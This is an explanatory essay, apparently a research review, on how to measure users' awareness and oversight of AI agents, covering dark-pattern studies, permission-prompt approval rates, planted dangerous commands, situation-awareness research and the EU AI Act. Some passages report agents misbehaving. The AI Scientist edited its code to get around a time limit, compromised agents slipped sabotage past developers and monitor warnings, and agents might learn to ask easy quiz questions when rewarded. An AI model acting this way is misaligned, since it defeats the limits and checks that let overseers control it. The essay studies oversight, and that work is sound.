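The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. As supervisors, they watched a recording of the agent at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

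In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. (The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, apparently counting the ties.) Some gains were large. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided a harmful default setting, compared with 33% of people working alone.

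The order was reversed when the researchers asked about awareness. Supervisors said in 66% of cases that they had noticed no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but the interviews support it. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed pressure tactics attached to other products. Two had looked only at the tab the agent opened.

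Supervisors could do better while noticing less partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulation they hadn't recognised. The agent, Operator, had also avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself in an earlier phase of the study, so a supervisor who let the recording play would probably have avoided many of them too.

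Supervisors also had trouble working out why the agent made its choices. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess, and eight described switching between its written plan and the browser, often missing actions as they did so. One assumed that the agent had bought the cheapest product but wasn't sure.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success in stopping visible problematic actions to the same extent.

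If a researcher counted only the final harm, the plan-based strategies would get credit for errors that never happened. To measure awareness, the researcher should count how many problems people noticed out of those they had a chance to see. Chen and colleagues' interviews with participants also suggest that a stop button isn't enough, because whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

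People also tend to miss problems when an agent is working against them. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people using compromised agents, found that few noticed anything wrong, and attributes this more to mistaken ideas about how agents work than to carelessness. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitoring system displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and they said they hadn't dwelt on the warnings.

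### What approval rates leave out

Companies that make agents already know how often users approve the agent's requests, a statistic that is easier to collect than test results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

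An approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of which are dangerous. An attentive user who rejects those three has an approval rate of 97%. So does an inattentive user who rejects three at random and has only about a 9% chance of stopping any of the dangerous ones. If none of the requests were dangerous, a user who understood every one might approve them all.

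A user's approval rate can also change while their awareness stays the same. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Such a rule removes requests the user would have approved anyway. The remaining requests are more likely to be questionable, so the approval rate may fall even if the user pays no more attention than before.

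Users may also have good reasons for approving quickly. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners examined requests depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also oversee agents before a run, by setting limits and agreeing on a plan, and after it, by reviewing the work. A developer who has confined the agent to a copy of the project, and who will read every change at the end, can reasonably approve most requests without much thought.

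A rejection is just as hard to interpret. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, far more often than they reject a single command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, and they may, since a plan is easier to read than a command. But users may also reject a sound plan because it made them realise they wanted something else.

A user can also read an agent's request for approval carefully and still misunderstand it. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. If it had asked first, the user might have approved, believing the job was theirs when it could have belonged to someone else.

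### Planting a dangerous request

A planted request solves part of this problem, because the researcher knows the user should reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

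About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who went through 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason than most users to be careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

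Even in this test, an approval doesn't show why the user approved, but asking them a question right after the click would help the tester find out. Suppose the agent in the hotel case had asked before connecting the calendar to the booking site, and the user had approved. The tester could hide the request and ask what the site can now see. A user who has no idea probably didn't read the request. One who answers "the dates of my stay" may have read it but misunderstood, and one who answers "all my appointments" knew what they were approving.

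## What a test score can justify

A user who approves a calendar connection and then correctly says that the booking site can see all their appointments knew what they were approving. A company that had collected many such answers might want to claim something stronger, namely that its users have their agents under control. That claim needs four premises:

1. To oversee an agent, a user has to know what it does.
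2. The test measures that knowledge.
3. Users who have the knowledge act on it.
4. Some score is high enough.

If any of these is false, users can score well and still have little control.

### How much a user needs to know

People delegate work to avoid dealing with the details. As Passi and Singh point out, agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. In the hotel case, answering one 15-second question about each of the 140 steps would take 35 minutes, and some people could do the whole job themselves in that time. Situation awareness doesn't require complete knowledge either. Green and colleagues describe it as knowing the information critical to the task at hand.

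Users also don't need to know a fact if someone or something else keeps track of it. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) defends a theory called distributed situation awareness, which holds that a whole system of people and tools has or loses awareness. On this view, the hotel user can forget about the receipts if the employer's expense software will flag them as missing in time. The right test would then cover the whole system. A tester could plant a receipt for the agent to throw away and see whether anyone recovers it before the claim is due.

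The lead researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed relied on a tool in this way. The agent had to work out from video when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground and when they were in the air. The researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, the analysis had gone wrong. But the plot can't reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The researcher could safely use the plot because he knew which errors it wouldn't show.

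Limits on the agent can also replace knowledge, as long as they hold. A user who has restricted the agent to refundable rates doesn't need to check the cancellation terms. Passi and Singh describe a limit that failed when the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, an agent that automates research. Each experiment had a time limit. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, and it reached its final result by getting around it.

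It is therefore reasonable for users not to know about something that a limit, a tool or another person reliably takes care of. But often nothing else takes care of a material action. If the agent accepts a dinner invitation, the acceptance in the sent folder won't keep the user from double-booking that evening. The first premise should therefore be narrowed to say that users need to know about the material actions that nobody and nothing else will deal with in time. If a user's accounts department checks everything, a tester can drop the questions about receipts, but should keep the one about the dinner.

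### Whether the answers measure awareness

Researchers have long disagreed about whether situation awareness explains anything. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of something worth studying but warned against treating it as a cause. An investigator might say that a pilot flew into a hill because he had lost situation awareness, and then cite the crash as evidence of the loss. This explanation is circular, and Flach thought such a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" would hold back research into real causes.

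In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended the criticism to other popular concepts in the field. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators stop checking automation because it usually works. They argued that folk models such as complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence can prove these models wrong, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

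Defenders of the concept of situation awareness reply that many experiments support it. They say researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that the criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings.

A quiz avoids the circular reasoning Flach describes if its evidence is independent of the outcome. If a user says the booking site can see only the dates of the stay, the tester has reason to believe the user misunderstood the permission, whether or not any harm follows. But a tester who infers from the missing receipts that the user was unaware, and then blames the loss on unawareness, is reasoning in a circle.

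Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies more strongly to total scores. Adding up answers about the room, the dinner and the calendar implies that they all measure a single quality, but the firefighters studied by Edgar and colleagues weren't consistent from one statement to the next. A tester can avoid much of the dispute by reporting that 31 of 50 users didn't know about the calendar access, without giving the group an awareness score. This is also more useful to whoever has to rewrite the agent's summary.

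The quiz provides information that measuring performance alone would miss, such as whether a user who left a receipt in the trash had overlooked it or didn't want the money. The doubts about halting a task and hiding the screen still apply, so a closed-book score shows what a user could recall under those conditions.

### Whether people act on what they know

Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept but distinguishes awareness from decisions and actions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a research seminar, list four things that effective oversight depends on:

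- **Epistemic access:** The overseer can find out the relevant facts.
- **Causal power:** The overseer can change what happens.
- **Self-control:** The overseer is able to act on their own judgement.
- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer wants to do the job properly.

A knowledge test measures only what users know, not whether they can or will act on it. The hotel user may know that the rate is non-refundable but have no way to get the money back. They may also know about the calendar access but keep putting off revoking it. A user whose employer loses the money may know about the receipts and not care.

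In research on operators, Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies put the average correlation between awareness and performance at 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that her method inflated these figures. Her averages left out every result that was not at least marginally significant. She also counted a paper as fully supporting the link if it contained at least one statistically significant positive result, so a paper with one such result out of ten counted as much as a paper with ten out of ten.

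Small samples make this worse. The median sample was 24 people, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so weaker correlations dropped out of the average. Running several tests also makes at least one significant result likely. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance, and with three independent tests the chance that at least one does is about 79%.

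Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of Endsley's papers and included all 241 reported correlations. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even this figure is uncertain, because ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, as Endsley did with her fighter pilots.

Endsley left results out because, she argued, not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is fair, since knowing about the agent's calendar access won't help anyone file an expense claim. But she used the results to decide what was relevant, so a result that went against the theory could hardly count against it. Dekker and Hollnagel make a similar complaint, that no evidence can prove a folk model wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by writing down beforehand which fact should lead to which action, for example that users who know about the calendar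 access will revoke it more often.

A larger analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found an even weaker relationship between awareness and performance. It combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60. The newest synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 265 results from 87 studies and describes the association as moderately positive. The two findings may be close, because researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

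To show what these numbers mean in practice, the table gives the share of the better-informed half of people who would also perform above the median, assuming knowledge and performance both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 50%.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Better-informed people who perform above the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Low end of the plausible range | 45% |
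| 0.26 | Average of 678 results | 58% |
| 0.46 | Endsley's average, weaker results left out | 65% |
| 0.60 | High end of the plausible range | 70% |

At the average correlation between knowledge and performance, 42% of the better-informed half would perform below the median. Knowledge helps predict performance, but it is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

The correlations also don't show that teaching people more would improve their performance. Skilled operators may know more about the situation and also perform better for other reasons, such as practice. Bakdash and colleagues warn that measures which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. The benefit of knowing more may also depend on how much someone already knows. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues found a curvilinear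 relationship between a team's awareness and its performance, so the same gain in awareness doesn't always go with the same gain in performance.

It is unclear how far these results apply to an agent's user. The user may have weeks to revoke a permission, so knowledge has more time to affect the outcome than it does in a cockpit. But many agent actions are complete before the user hears of them, and then even perfect knowledge may change nothing. Scores may also not carry over from one task to another. Of the seven factors that the 2026 synthesis examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. A developer may know exactly what an agent did to a program but very little about what it did in an inbox.

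### Comparing two interfaces

No single score is enough for every purpose, because some wrong conclusions do more harm than others. Comparing two designs is the easiest use to defend. If researchers randomly assign users to two versions of an agent's closing summary and ask everyone the same questions about the same run, most flaws in the test affect both groups. The researchers don't need to set a pass mark or know how any particular user did.

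Researchers need to limit their conclusion to what they measured. Suppose a new summary raises knowledge scores by half a standard deviation. With about 63 users in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The researchers may also want to know whether users end up better off, for example by revoking unwanted access in time. If knowledge affects such outcomes as strongly as the average correlation of 0.26 suggests, the improvement would be 0.13 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 930 users in each group.

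A quiz is much easier to run, and a designer can reasonably use it to choose the summary that leaves users better informed, since switching back is easy if the choice turns out to be wrong. But the quiz alone doesn't justify advertising the new summary as safer. The designer should also check users' confidence, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more of them.

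### Judging one user

An employer who wants to use a score to decide who may supervise an agent needs much stronger evidence, because errors no longer average out over a group. On a quiz of 20 statements with a pass mark of 16, someone who would get 85% of all possible statements right has a 17% chance of failing, and someone who would get 70% right has a 24% chance of passing. If the employer tests equal numbers of both, about 22% of the people who pass will come from the less informed group.

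A single run of an agent rarely provides enough facts for a longer quiz, but the employer could combine results from many runs, as long as the tasks are similar and the agent's summaries reported the facts being tested.

How much evidence a test must provide also depends on what happens to people who score low. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. These measures do little harm to an attentive person who misses one error by chance, but a single miss would be far too little evidence for firing someone.

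Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Overseers who know that their job depends on finding planted errors will learn what planted errors look like. They may get better at the test but still miss the agent's real mistakes, which look different.

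### Making the agent wait for an answer

A product could also require users to answer a question before an agent proceeds. In the hotel case, before the agent connects the calendar to the booking site, the user might see the question "What will the site be able to see?" instead of an "Allow" button. The user would have to choose one of two answers, "the dates of the stay" or "every appointment".

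Mitchell and colleagues recommend two similar measures. Action gating requires explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. Reasoning probes are questions that prompt users to reflect at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. These questions may make users think, but they have no answer key, so they can't establish whether users understood.

The case for a compulsory question is that the user answers it while they can still refuse the action. A quiz after the run might reveal that the user misunderstood the calendar permission, but by then the site may have copied the appointments. Passi and Singh also argue that oversight needs deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or stop an agent's work. Six questions, one for each material action in the hotel run, would take about a minute and a half.

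However, the product would have to recognise all six actions in advance. It can easily detect a payment, an outgoing email or a new permission, but it has no such signal for the receipts, because the agent mistook them for newsletters. It might ask the user how many newsletters the agent is about to delete and mark "410" as correct, so the user would pass the quiz by repeating the agent's error. A compulsory question therefore works best when the answer comes from a source other than the agent's judgement, such as the hotel's cancellation terms or the calendar's permission settings.

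Users may also learn to pass without thinking. If "every appointment" is always the right answer, they will soon choose it by habit. If a wrong answer only brings the question back, they can choose the other option. It would help to vary the questions and their answers, and to ask only about actions with serious consequences. Testers rejected Anthropic's planted command less often late in a session, possibly because of approval fatigue, which could affect questions as well as approval buttons.

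Some users will resent being questioned. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI. Users who find the questions tiresome might turn them off, grant broader permissions so that the questions appear less often, or switch to an agent that doesn't ask them. Those who keep answering would then look better informed than users in general.

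The questions could also affect how developers train agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans too readily, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. Similarly, if developers rewarded an agent when users answered its quiz questions correctly, it could learn to ask easy ones. Someone other than the agent should therefore write the questions, and developers shouldn't use the pass rate as a training signal.

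Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures and call for other researchers to evaluate them. A trial could use Anthropic's planted command. One group would see ordinary permission prompts, and another would have to answer a question before approving. A third would wait just as long without a question, to show whether any benefit came from the question or the delay. The researchers would need about 185 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from Anthropic's 13.6% to 25%.

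The trial should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a question that frightens people into rejecting everything would appear to work. Some dangerous requests should come without a question, because people may look carefully at the requests they are quizzed on and assume the others are safe.

### Who is responsible after a correct answer

A compulsory question leaves a record that a company could use against the user. If the booking site later leaks the user's appointments, the company can show that the user knew the site could read them and approved anyway. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped to cause. The record shows only that the user understood one permission, not that they could have booked the room without granting it or had any way to judge how well the site protects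 its data.

In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that overseers are effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions, and that effectiveness requires both enough control over the system and access to the facts. On this account, a correct test answer can't make users responsible for something they had no power to change. Passi and Singh conclude that organisations that deploy agents should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

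The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the developers of these systems to make effective human oversight possible. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

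Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar whose talk also appears in Langer and colleagues' report, explains how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The developer decides which oversight measures are appropriate and either builds them into the system or describes them in its instructions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require private users, such as someone booking their own hotel room, to oversee anything.

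These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 sets no comprehension test or pass mark. An employer that has to show its overseers are competent could use a quiz as part of the evidence, for instance to show that they know what an agent can do with its permissions. It would need other evidence that they are able and authorized to stop the agent. Lauber-Rönsberg leaves open when oversight is effective enough and how to achieve that with more autonomous agents.
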